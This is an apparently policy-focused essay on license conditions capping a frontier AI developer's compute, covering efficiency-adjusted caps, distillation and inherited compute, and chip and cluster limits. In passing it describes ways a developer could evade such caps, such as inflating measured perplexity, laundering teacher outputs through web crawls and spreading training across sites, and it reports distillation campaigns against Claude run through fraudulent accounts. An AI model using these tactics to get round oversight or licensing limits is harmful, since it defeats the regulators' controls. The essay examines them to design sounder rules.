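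McCandlish seems to have the stronger argument about the threshold. The 10^26 line dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. If efficiency has improved by a factor of 2.15 a year, which is close to the bottom of the range of estimates, 10^25 FLOP today can achieve what took 10^26 then. Sacks has a point about who would bear the burden, since efficiency gains also bring 10^25 within reach of smaller companies, though Anthropic's recommendation covers only large developers.

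A regulator who shared Sacks's estimate of the frontier might cap Anthropic at 10^26 FLOP, believing this was a tenfold cut, even though most of the company's 2026 models would have fit under the cap. The starting figure for any cut should come from the licensee's audited records, which a regulator can demand as part of the license.

### More computation per answer

A licensee can also improve a finished model's results without further training, by giving it more computation for each answer. This is called inference scaling. The model can reason at greater length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best.

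If a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and an automatic test can recognize a correct solution, 50 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. For a model with 200 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 50 attempts take 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or about three and a half minutes on one H100 at peak speed. This compute doesn't count toward a cap on training compute. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes and many tasks have no automatic test.

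Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives a starker hypothetical example, in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. Ansari also surveys the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

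The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's "training". In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that a regulator would have to stretch that word a long way to cover what makes reasoning models capable. A license condition can solve part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning, which reasoning models use heavily, as training. It should not count the computation spent on answering users, because a licensee could then breach its cap merely by having many customers. Limits on inference fit better in a cap on use, and a capability evaluation should give the model as much computation per answer as the licensee could realistically afford.

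### Whether efficiency gains need scale

Defenders of a fixed cap can reply that the formula for effective compute exaggerates what a capped developer can achieve, because some improvements help only large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better ratio of training data to parameters.

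If this is how progress works, much of it came from a few inventions whose benefits grew as developers added compute. The study concludes that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress by making gains harder to discover as well as harder to use. Practitioners' experience also supports this. Epoch AI's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones.

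*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model of an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability C equals the quality of the algorithms A times training compute T. The alternative is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a cap holds T at 10, in arbitrary units. As A rises from 4 to 10, capability rises from 40 to 100. After that, better algorithms add nothing, and capability is still 100 at A = 30. In this model, a fixed cap eventually stops progress, but if the regulator then lifts it and T rises to 30, capability jumps ninefold to 900.

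There are three reasons not to rely on this. Gundlach's team ran its experiments between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, and a cap of 10^26 is a thousand times higher than that. A licensee capped at 10^26 already trains models large enough to benefit from the transformer. Even by the study's own estimate, efficiency at 10^23 FLOP improved by an average factor of 2.23 a year.

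Better data may also matter more than better algorithms. Epoch AI's essay notes that capabilities had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and gives better data as the more likely explanation. The McCandlish disclosure fits that pattern, although it covers the compute used to train released models and not the compute Anthropic used for experiments along the way. If large experiments produce the gains, a cap on each model's training compute will slow progress only when the license also limits research compute.

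The economics paper also raises the possibility that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A capped licensee would presumably look for methods that work at a fixed scale instead. It could also copy improvements that its uncapped rivals discover and publish. If the cap applies to only one company, this copying may be the most serious weakness in the argument from scale, because large experiments would continue elsewhere.

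### Caps that fall on a schedule

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rises. If the regulator divides a cap of 10^26 FLOP by 3 each year, the cap falls to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and with g = 3 the licensee's effective compute is unchanged. If g is actually only 2, the same schedule cuts effective compute to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the original allowance. The table gives the effective compute that various schedules permit after two years.

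| Schedule | Cap after two years (FLOP) | Effective compute if g = 2 | If g = 3 | If g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 10^28 |
| Divided by 2 each year | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Divided by 3 each year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Divided by 10 each year | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 |

A schedule's great legal advantage is that everyone can work out the limit for any date in advance. But errors in g compound, so after two years a wrong guess matters far more than the accounting errors of about 30% in the previous section.

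I would divide by 2, the bottom of the Epoch AI range, and leave any steeper cut to an evidence-based review. This will probably be too lenient, but the regulator can correct that later, and a licensee has a stronger objection to a cap that tightens by accident than to one that loosens by accident.

If the cap drops once a year, the licensee has an incentive to rush a large run through in the last weeks before the drop. Lowering the cap monthly removes most of that incentive, and halving it over a year requires a cut of about 5.6% a month. Each run should be subject to the cap in force on the day it ends, which is fair if the licensee has known the schedule from the start.

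If the license counts compute by lineage, a model that lawfully used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the first month will soon exceed the falling limit. The licensee could not then train it further, even to repair a safety flaw. The condition should give such models a small separate allowance for maintenance, perhaps 1% of their original compute.

### Resetting the cap by review

A review can account for changes in efficiency since the regulator set the cap. Under SB 53, for example, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the definition of a "frontier model", with the first report due by 1 January 2027 (California Department of Technology, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can determine in advance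 if the law covers them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good criteria for a cap as well. But the department only makes recommendations, and a regulator supervising one licensee would need the power to change the cap.

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the US House of Representatives, requires a review of its compute threshold at least every two years. The official in charge must take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" but cannot lower the threshold, even though greater algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it. Allowing only increases protects small developers from a law that gradually extends to them, which may be why the sponsors chose this rule, but copying it into a cap would be a mistake. Two years is also a long interval, because effective compute grows ninefold between reviews at g = 3 and a hundredfold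 at g = 10.

For a single licensee, the regulator could measure g directly. The licensee would deposit the code and data for a reference model at the start. At each review it would train that model again, first by the old method and then by its current one, and an auditor would compare the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The licensee would have an incentive to leave its best methods out of the test, so the auditor would need to check which methods its production runs use. If gains grow with scale, a small test would also understate them. The Gundlach study's comparison would have put the transformer's advantage at 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP, but at 26 with thirty times the compute. It would be sensible to run the test at two or three sizes and treat the result as a lower bound.

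### Tying the cap to what models can do

The regulator could also avoid estimating g by measuring the result of training directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes something similar, with pre-training loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Because compute and better pre-training methods both lower loss, the limit wouldn't need adjusting as pre-training became more efficient. The milestone would serve much the same purpose as release criteria in a license.

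The main problem with a limit on pre-training loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes on behalf of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A licensee under a loss limit would therefore have good reason to put its effort into reinforcement learning.

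A developer could also inflate its model's measured loss to make the model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test text, its perplexity is infinite, and it would comply with any perplexity limit. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but perhaps not a subtler one, such as an unusual way of splitting text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

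A direct capability evaluation covers reinforcement learning and, if the testers allow enough computation, inference scaling. The license condition could automatically lower the compute limit for the next run when any model trained under the cap scores above a stated level. The regulator would then learn that the cap was too loose only after the licensee had built the model, so the condition should also require tests on saved versions during the run and a pause if one scores above the level.

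None of these remedies stops the licensee from discovering methods that it is not yet allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues call these accumulated methods an overhang and warn that a company could catch up very quickly once a limit ends, or that others could steal the methods in the meantime. If the cap has fallen to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP over two years and the regulator restores it to 10^26 in one step, the licensee can quadruple its physical compute and apply two years of unused improvements to all of it. Once the licensee has met the release criteria, the regulator could instead double the limit in stages, testing the resulting model before each further increase.

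## Distillation and other models built from earlier models

A compute cap limits the compute a licensee can use to train a new model, but that model can get much of its ability from an older one. In distillation, a small model (the student) is trained on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Suppose the cap is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the licensee already owns a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The licensee uses the teacher to generate answers to millions of problems, then trains a student on those answers with 10^24 FLOP. The student uses a thirtieth of the cap if only its own training compute counts, but nearly seven times the cap if the teacher's compute counts too.

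The same question arises for every derived model, meaning one that a developer makes by modifying an earlier model or training substantially on its outputs.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, and records the teacher's answers, usually throwing out the wrong ones. It then trains the student to predict each recorded answer token by token. This takes little compute because the search for methods that work already took place during the teacher's training.

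Anyone who can buy a teacher model's answers can train another model on them, since this kind of distillation needs only text. The text is much more useful when it includes the teacher's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model from Meta solved 3% of a set of school maths problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Worked solutions helped far less on harder problems, raising the score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

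A developer that holds the teacher's weights can also use its internal signals. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the teacher gives 90% to "Canberra" and 7% to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a text record keeps only the word "Canberra", whereas the full list also shows which mistake is tempting. The developer trains the student to minimize the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

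loss = sum over all tokens v of p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each token. The training data then contains no text by the teacher, so any rule based on counting the teacher's words would fail to cover it.

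*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes two other uses of a teacher that leave no teacher-written text in the data. A developer can have the teacher filter errors and duplicates out of existing training material, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

### How much ability the student keeps

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, gave an early public demonstration in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 and several models distilled from it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four of these distilled models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on competition maths (AIME), a broader set of maths problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

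| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student kept 95% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 70% on AIME. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. By the usual formula, training the 32B student on that much takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 that R1 took. This comparison understates the total compute behind the student, because it leaves out the pre-training that Alibaba had already done on the Qwen model.

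Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes that distillation cuts compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks. Savings on a single benchmark can be far larger, reaching several orders of magnitude on MATH. According to the essay, a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher would be unlikely to keep the same broad set of abilities.

Experiments from 2026 mostly show that students do worse away from the material they trained on. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter student trained on just 37 of its teacher's solutions. On 44 tasks unlike the training tasks, the teacher succeeded at 20 and the student at 9 in one round and 11 in another. The student reaches 70% of the teacher's score if success in either round counts, but that gives it two attempts to the teacher's one. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*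 (2026), distillation helped little or did harm on 4 of 15 reasoning tasks in one setting and 5 of 15 in another.

Broader data can close much of the gap. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter student that learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. When it learned only from school maths problems, the student scored lower on other tests than it had at the start. When the researchers added 10% of more varied data, it beat its starting scores on all five benchmarks and matched the teacher on AIME, where a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

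A White House memorandum of April 2026 asserted that models from unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Both claims could be right, because developers rarely stop at distillation. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

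Benchmark scores are poor evidence of what a student model inherited. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's score and still lose abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. A student can also gain abilities that nobody tried to transfer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports internal research in which distillation from a frontier model helped a student toward dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the training exchanges contained little on those subjects. So a regulator cannot safely exempt a student just because its training data looks harmless.

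### Distillation by competitors

Competitors can distill a model without its developer's consent. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone and described campaigns by six other Chinese laboratories.

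That month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Lambert is less alarmed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He describes the benefits as very uneven and most of the activity as fairly benign, with developers using many tokens to refine existing data into a few good tokens.

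Nobody outside the companies can determine how much distilled data contributed to a model's capabilities. CNAS says a proper measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Even identifying which teacher models a student model learned from is difficult. The agencies' list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after R1, so the list cannot be a record of what went into the original R1.

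A license condition that depended on how much a student model derived from its teacher would have the same difficulty. The regulator could demand the licensee's records but would still have to choose a rule for turning them into a number.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Take the student that used 10^24 FLOP and the teacher that used 2 × 10^26. Suppose the student has 20 billion parameters and trained on 8.3 trillion tokens, of which the teacher wrote 100 billion. If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token, writing them took 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 10^23 FLOP. Five plausible rules give these totals:

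| What the student inherits | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^24 |
| The compute spent writing the answers | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| The teacher's training compute, in proportion to its 1.2% share of the tokens | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| The larger of the two models' training compute | 2 × 10^26 |
| All of the teacher's training compute | 2.01 × 10^26 |

The European Commission's guidelines come closest to the second rule. Casper and colleagues favour full inheritance and cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of R1, the teacher model used to improve it.

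Proportional inheritance, which counts a teacher's compute toward the student's total according to the teacher's share of the training tokens, fails when a small amount of teacher data adds a lot of capability. If a developer adds 4 billion tokens from a teacher like R1 to a training set of 15 trillion, the teacher's share is under 0.03%. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the student would inherit only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, although those tokens might account for most of its skill at competition maths.

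Counting only the larger model fails over several generations. Under a cap of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a licensee could train model A to the limit, use it to teach model B, and then use B to teach model C, spending another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on each. Every model would comply, but C would depend on 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training in total. CNAS describes this kind of cycle, in which developers feed the gains from one model's post-training into the pre-training of the next.

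Full inheritance is the safest of the five options, provided the license counts each training run once. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and then used R1 to improve V3, so adding the two models' totals would count V3's pre-training twice. The licensee should list every distinct training run that contributed to a model and add up the compute they used.

The rule is also severe, because developers routinely use last year's model to generate training data for this year's. A licensee could exhaust a cap of 3 × 10^25 in two generations of modestly sized models. The regulator has to account for inherited compute when setting the cap, because a figure borrowed from a rule that doesn't count it would be far too low.

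### Where the earlier model comes from

When a licensee distills its own older model, counting that model's training compute toward the student's total is practical and fair, because the licensee has the records and paid for the original training. But if the regulator sets the cap at the size of the licensee's current model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a student of that model that adds only 10^24 FLOP comes to 2.01 × 10^26 and breaches the cap by half a percent. Anthropic notes that frontier laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller versions for customers, and a regulator has no obvious reason to stop this. The license could exempt a student that uses less than, say, 5% of its teacher's compute and scores no higher than the teacher on a capability evaluation. The exemption should end if the licensee uses the student to build anything larger.

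Sometimes the teacher is an earlier version of the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers who use a version saved before fine-tuning to restore abilities that fine-tuning erased. Counting each training run once covers this case, because the saved version is already one of the student's ancestors.

*An affiliate's model.* Inheritance is fair here too, since otherwise a parent company could train the teacher in one subsidiary and the student in another. The license must require the licensee to obtain its affiliates' records, and it must define "affiliate" well. The FRONTIER Act's definition, in the July text from the US House of Representatives, is a poor template. It covers entities that control, or are controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this omits a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A license should cover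 direct and indirect control, and probably any company the licensee shares model weights with.

*A rival's commercial model.* A capped licensee gains most from this route, because a rival's newer model may have abilities that the cap prevents the licensee from building itself. Inherited compute is also hardest to determine here. An outside estimate of the rival's training compute that could be wrong by a factor of three won't support a finding of breach. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates for purchased queries and note that the price paid, at least, is easy to audit. That is adequate for a reporting rule, but for a cap it seems better to drop the inherited figure and limit the number of tokens the licensee may take from rivals' models for training.

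Even an honest licensee may not know whose model it is using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi models. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A licensee that trains on a mislabelled teacher model's outputs should be liable only if it knew about the mislabelling or failed to make reasonable checks.

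Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If a cap lasts two years and ignores downloaded models, the licensee can use them to stay within about four months of the frontier, perhaps closer with some training of its own. Full inheritance would prevent this, but it would also forbid the licensee to build on models that anyone can download. Casper and colleagues exempt free open resources partly for this reason and partly because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace. They suggest, however, that regulators may want special rules for open models already above a threshold.

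The exemption makes sense for a general threshold, but it would undo much of a sanction aimed at one company, which has far more compute to add to an open model than a hobbyist. The regulator could instead publish a list of large open models, assign each a compute figure, and count that figure toward the cap whenever the licensee trains a listed model further or uses it as a teacher. The figures might be inaccurate, but the licensee would know them before it started training.

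*A purchased or merged model.* A condition that the licensee "may not train" a model above the cap doesn't stop it from acquiring a start-up that has already trained one with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, or from buying the weights. The condition should therefore say "train or acquire". Counting the seller's training compute against the licensee's cap is fair because the licensee chooses to buy, and the licensee can find out how much was used by refusing to complete the deal until the seller hands over its training records. If a larger company buys the licensee, the purchase shouldn't put the buyer's existing models in breach, but the licensee should not be able to use them as teachers or starting points.

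Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. In the earlier lineage example, each of the two descendants complies with a cap of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the licensee merges them, the compute in the merged model's ancestry totals (2 + 0.9 + 0.9) × 10^25 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the cap. The same count should apply when a developer trains several specialists and distills them into one student, another practice that Hugging Face describes.

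### The FRONTIER Act's clause on derived models

The most relevant legislative text is section 8(d)(3) of the FRONTIER Act. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a named frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Paragraph (d)(3) would extend the order to models modified or derived from that model, but would treat the two groups differently.

An order covers any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, compression or merging. The text sets no minimum amount of modification, so an hour of fine-tuning is enough. This rule is strict but clear, and a license could copy it almost unchanged.

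The order covers derived models only if they are developed after the developer receives it and are "trained, in substantial part, on the outputs, weights, or internal representations" of the named model. The Secretary may narrow both rules in a particular order. Neither rule depends on model size, so an order could cover a student model trained with 10^24 FLOP. But the same student wouldn't be subject to the bill's ordinary duties, because the bill's definition of a frontier model starts above 10^26 operations and doesn't mention a teacher's compute.

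The bill leaves "in substantial part" undefined. It could refer to a share of the tokens, of the compute or of the student's ability, and these measures can give very different results. In the example above, the teacher wrote 0.03% of the tokens. A developer could cite that figure and argue, as the Zyphra researcher does, that distillation was only a starting point for the model. The regulator could reply, as the security agencies do, that distillation is the core of the method. To prove its case, either side would have to train the model twice, once with distillation and once without.

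Public web data makes this harder. People post model outputs online, mostly without labels, and any later model trained on web data will absorb some of them. If 1% of a 15-trillion-token web dataset came from the named model, that would be 150 billion tokens, as many as the low estimate for the Chinese campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. Deliberately distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens. A developer that only collected web pages could therefore fail a test based on the share of all training tokens, while one that set out to copy the model could pass.

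The clause also misses some models that are distilled indirectly from the named model. Suppose a student model is trained on the named model's outputs, and a third model is trained on the student's. The order covers the student, but it doesn't cover the third model if that model was never trained on the named model's own outputs. The Secretary could amend the order to name the student, but only after learning that the student exists.

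The date is another weak point because a developer that expects an order can distill the model first. The text also leaves unclear whether a student model halfway through training when the order arrived was "developed after" it. It would be simpler for a license condition to cover any student whose training ends after the order takes effect.

### Measurable substitutes for "in substantial part"

A license can replace the phrase with facts that appear in records. One possible definition, for a license that lists the relevant teachers, is this:

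> A model is derived from a listed model if the licensee, an affiliate or a contractor (a) started its training from the listed model's weights, (b) trained it to match the listed model's probabilities or internal representations, or (c) used in its training more than 100 million tokens that the listed model generated, scored or selected, directly or through other models.

Parts (a) and (b) need no minimum, because nobody copies weights or matches probabilities by accident. The words "scored or selected" cover grading and data filtering, and "through other models" covers indirect use through intermediate models. The figure of 100 million tokens is a judgement, set at a fortieth of what was used to distill R1 to allow for incidental use. It would not have covered the student model that learned from 37 solutions, but that model scored only half as high as its teacher on unfamiliar tasks.

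An absolute number of tokens also works better than a percentage, since a licensee can shrink a percentage by adding web text. If the regulator prefers a percentage, it should measure it separately for each stage of training, because four billion tokens are a negligible part of pre-training data but can be nearly all of a fine-tuning dataset.

The licensee shouldn't have to count outputs that it collected in an ordinary crawl of public web pages, unless it selected pages because they contained a listed model's outputs. This exception must also exclude anything that the licensee, an affiliate or a contractor put online. Otherwise, the licensee could avoid counting the teacher's outputs by posting them online and then collecting them in a crawl.

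All of this depends on requiring licensees to record data provenance. For each dataset, the licensee would log the source, the date, the number of tokens and any model that wrote, scored or filtered them. These entries could go in the itemized compute reports that Casper and colleagues propose. If a dataset outside the web exception has no record, the license could treat it as written by a listed model unless the licensee shows otherwise. Without that presumption, licensees would have an incentive to lose their records.

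## Capping cluster size and total chip holdings

A training run can break a compute cap before anyone outside the company knows, because logs show that a model has passed 3 × 10^25 FLOP only after the computation is done. Buying chips is slower and more visible. A company that wants another 50,000 chips has to order them, wait for delivery and find a building with enough power, which gives the regulator months to compare the order with the limit on the licensee's holdings.

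A limit on chips also avoids most disputes about what counts as training. Generating synthetic data, failed runs and reinforcement learning all use chip time, so nobody has to classify them. But answering customers' queries also uses chip time, which is the main difficulty with this approach.

### Units of hardware

A cap on peak speed is ambiguous unless it specifies the type of arithmetic, because a chip has several peak speeds. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Manufacturers often double these figures for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. A limit of 10^20 operations per second could therefore allow about 101,000 H100s measured at 16-bit speed, 51,000 at 8-bit speed, or 25,000 at sparse 8-bit speed.

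The H100-equivalent puts different chips on one scale, but it depends on the same choice of number format. Scher and colleagues define it by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI uses each chip's maximum 8-bit speed. A chip that runs at 989 trillion operations a second in both formats is one H100-equivalent under the first definition and half of one under the second. Scher and colleagues also offer a version that multiplies speed by the number of bits, which for an H100 gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. Since halving the bits usually doubles the speed, most chips score about the same in either format. Where the scores differ, a license can use the higher one.

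Neither unit reflects memory, which limits the size of the model that a machine can hold. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. A model with 200 billion parameters takes 400 GB to store in 16-bit form, so it needs at least five H100s, however fast they are. Network speed affects how well chips work together on one job, so it helps define a cluster, but it is no use for measuring a company's total holdings.

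Megawatts are easier for an outsider to check. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, or very roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. At that average, 20 megawatts can power about 30,000 H100-equivalents. If the next generation of chips does twice the work per watt, 20 megawatts will power 60,000. A cap fixed in megawatts would therefore loosen with each more efficient generation of chips. A fixed figure is good enough for deciding which building projects get faster permits, and a July 2025 White House order uses 100 megawatts of new AI load for that purpose.

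### Four definitions of a large cluster

Each of the following texts defines the kind of cluster or data center that some other rule covers, but none caps how many chips one company can hold. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its location and computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a revised definition in the Federal Register (2024).

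The MIRI treaty would forbid clusters above its limit outside monitored sites. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes a list of further laws.

| Text | Size | What makes it one cluster or site | Rough size in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
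| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | One data center, and links over 100 Gbit/s | 25,000 to 101,000 |
| Commerce proposal | Over 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | Links over 300 Gbit/s, in any number of buildings | 51,000 to 101,000 |
| MIRI treaty | Over 16 H100-equivalents in speed, or over 1,280 GB of memory | Same location, or links over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work | 16 |
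| S. 4214 | Over 20 megawatts with high-power racks or liquid cooling, or any AI use "at scale" | Same, adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites under common control | 30,000 for the megawatt test |

The executive order's definition required a cluster to meet every condition, so a company could escape it by failing any one, for instance by putting half the chips in a second building. Under the treaty, meeting any one of the three conditions is enough, so a company has to avoid them all. This difference probably matters more than the choice of figures. The Commerce proposal dropped the single-building condition but tripled the required link speed. A large cluster in one building with 200 Gbit/s links would have met the order's definition but not the department's.

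Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because few individuals own that many. They calculate that such a cluster would need about two years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization. A lower figure would be harder to enforce. They consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A frontier developer could not operate with 16 chips, but it is sensible to require a licensee to register each cluster larger than that.

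S. 4214 has looser wording. The bill gives no figure for "at scale", which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rule by building at 19 megawatts but leaves other developers unsure whether it covers them. The phrase "otherwise connected" is worse, because if it includes fiber-optic cable, nearly every data center a company operates could count as part of one site.

### How much training a number of chips allows

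A limit on chips restrains training only by slowing it. The table assumes a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization.

| Chips | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 3 × 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.4 years | 7.9 years |
| 8,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 108 days | 1 year |
| 30,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 29 days | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 9 days | 29 days |

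To keep a licensee below 10^26 FLOP for a year through a chip limit alone, the regulator would have to set the limit at about 8,000 chips, or about 2,400 to keep it below 3 × 10^25. Both figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. If the licensee trains in 8-bit format at the same utilization, 8,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in six months.

A regulator might hope that no developer would bother with a run lasting a whole year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues for the longest run worth starting. If a run takes too long, a later one with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it:

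longest useful run = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in methods + growth in spending)

Rahman assumes that computing speed per dollar currently grows 1.37-fold a year, methods improve 3-fold and spending grows 3.5-fold. As continuous rates (natural logarithms), these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67. The longest useful run is the reciprocal of that sum, about four and a half months (0.375 years).

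Under a cap fixed in H100-equivalents, the licensee can no longer add speed by buying newer chips or spending more. Only the improvement in methods remains, so the longest useful run becomes 1/1.10 years, or about 11 months. A regulator who based the cap on how long developers usually train would therefore set it too high.

### Why a limit on one site is weak

Suppose the license allows 30,000 chips at any one site but does not limit the number of sites, and the licensee builds four. With each site working alone, the company can train four models of 10^26 FLOP each in 96 days. The sites could also work together, since Rahman found, in modeling published in May 2026, that training spread over many small sites is feasible at extra cost.

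The best way to keep a licensee from avoiding a cap by dividing its chips among more buildings is to count every chip it has, wherever it is. Dividing them then gains the licensee nothing unless it also hides some.

Registering clusters makes them harder to hide. Rahman recommends registering any cluster that exceeds the combined speed or memory of 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site that uses them can hold a larger model without exceeding a limit on speed. Rahman estimates that adding the memory test would raise the cost of secretly training a 10^25 FLOP model by about half. Rahman describes the MIRI definition as covering only speed, but the treaty text compared above already includes the memory test.

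Rahman also favors a registry that records who holds each chip, when it changes hands and when it is retired. Dispersed training wastes some computation, so it needs more chips in total, and a registry covering most chips makes the extra ones harder to obtain. These remedies should work better against a licensee than against an unknown evader, since the regulator already knows the company's name and can demand its accounts.

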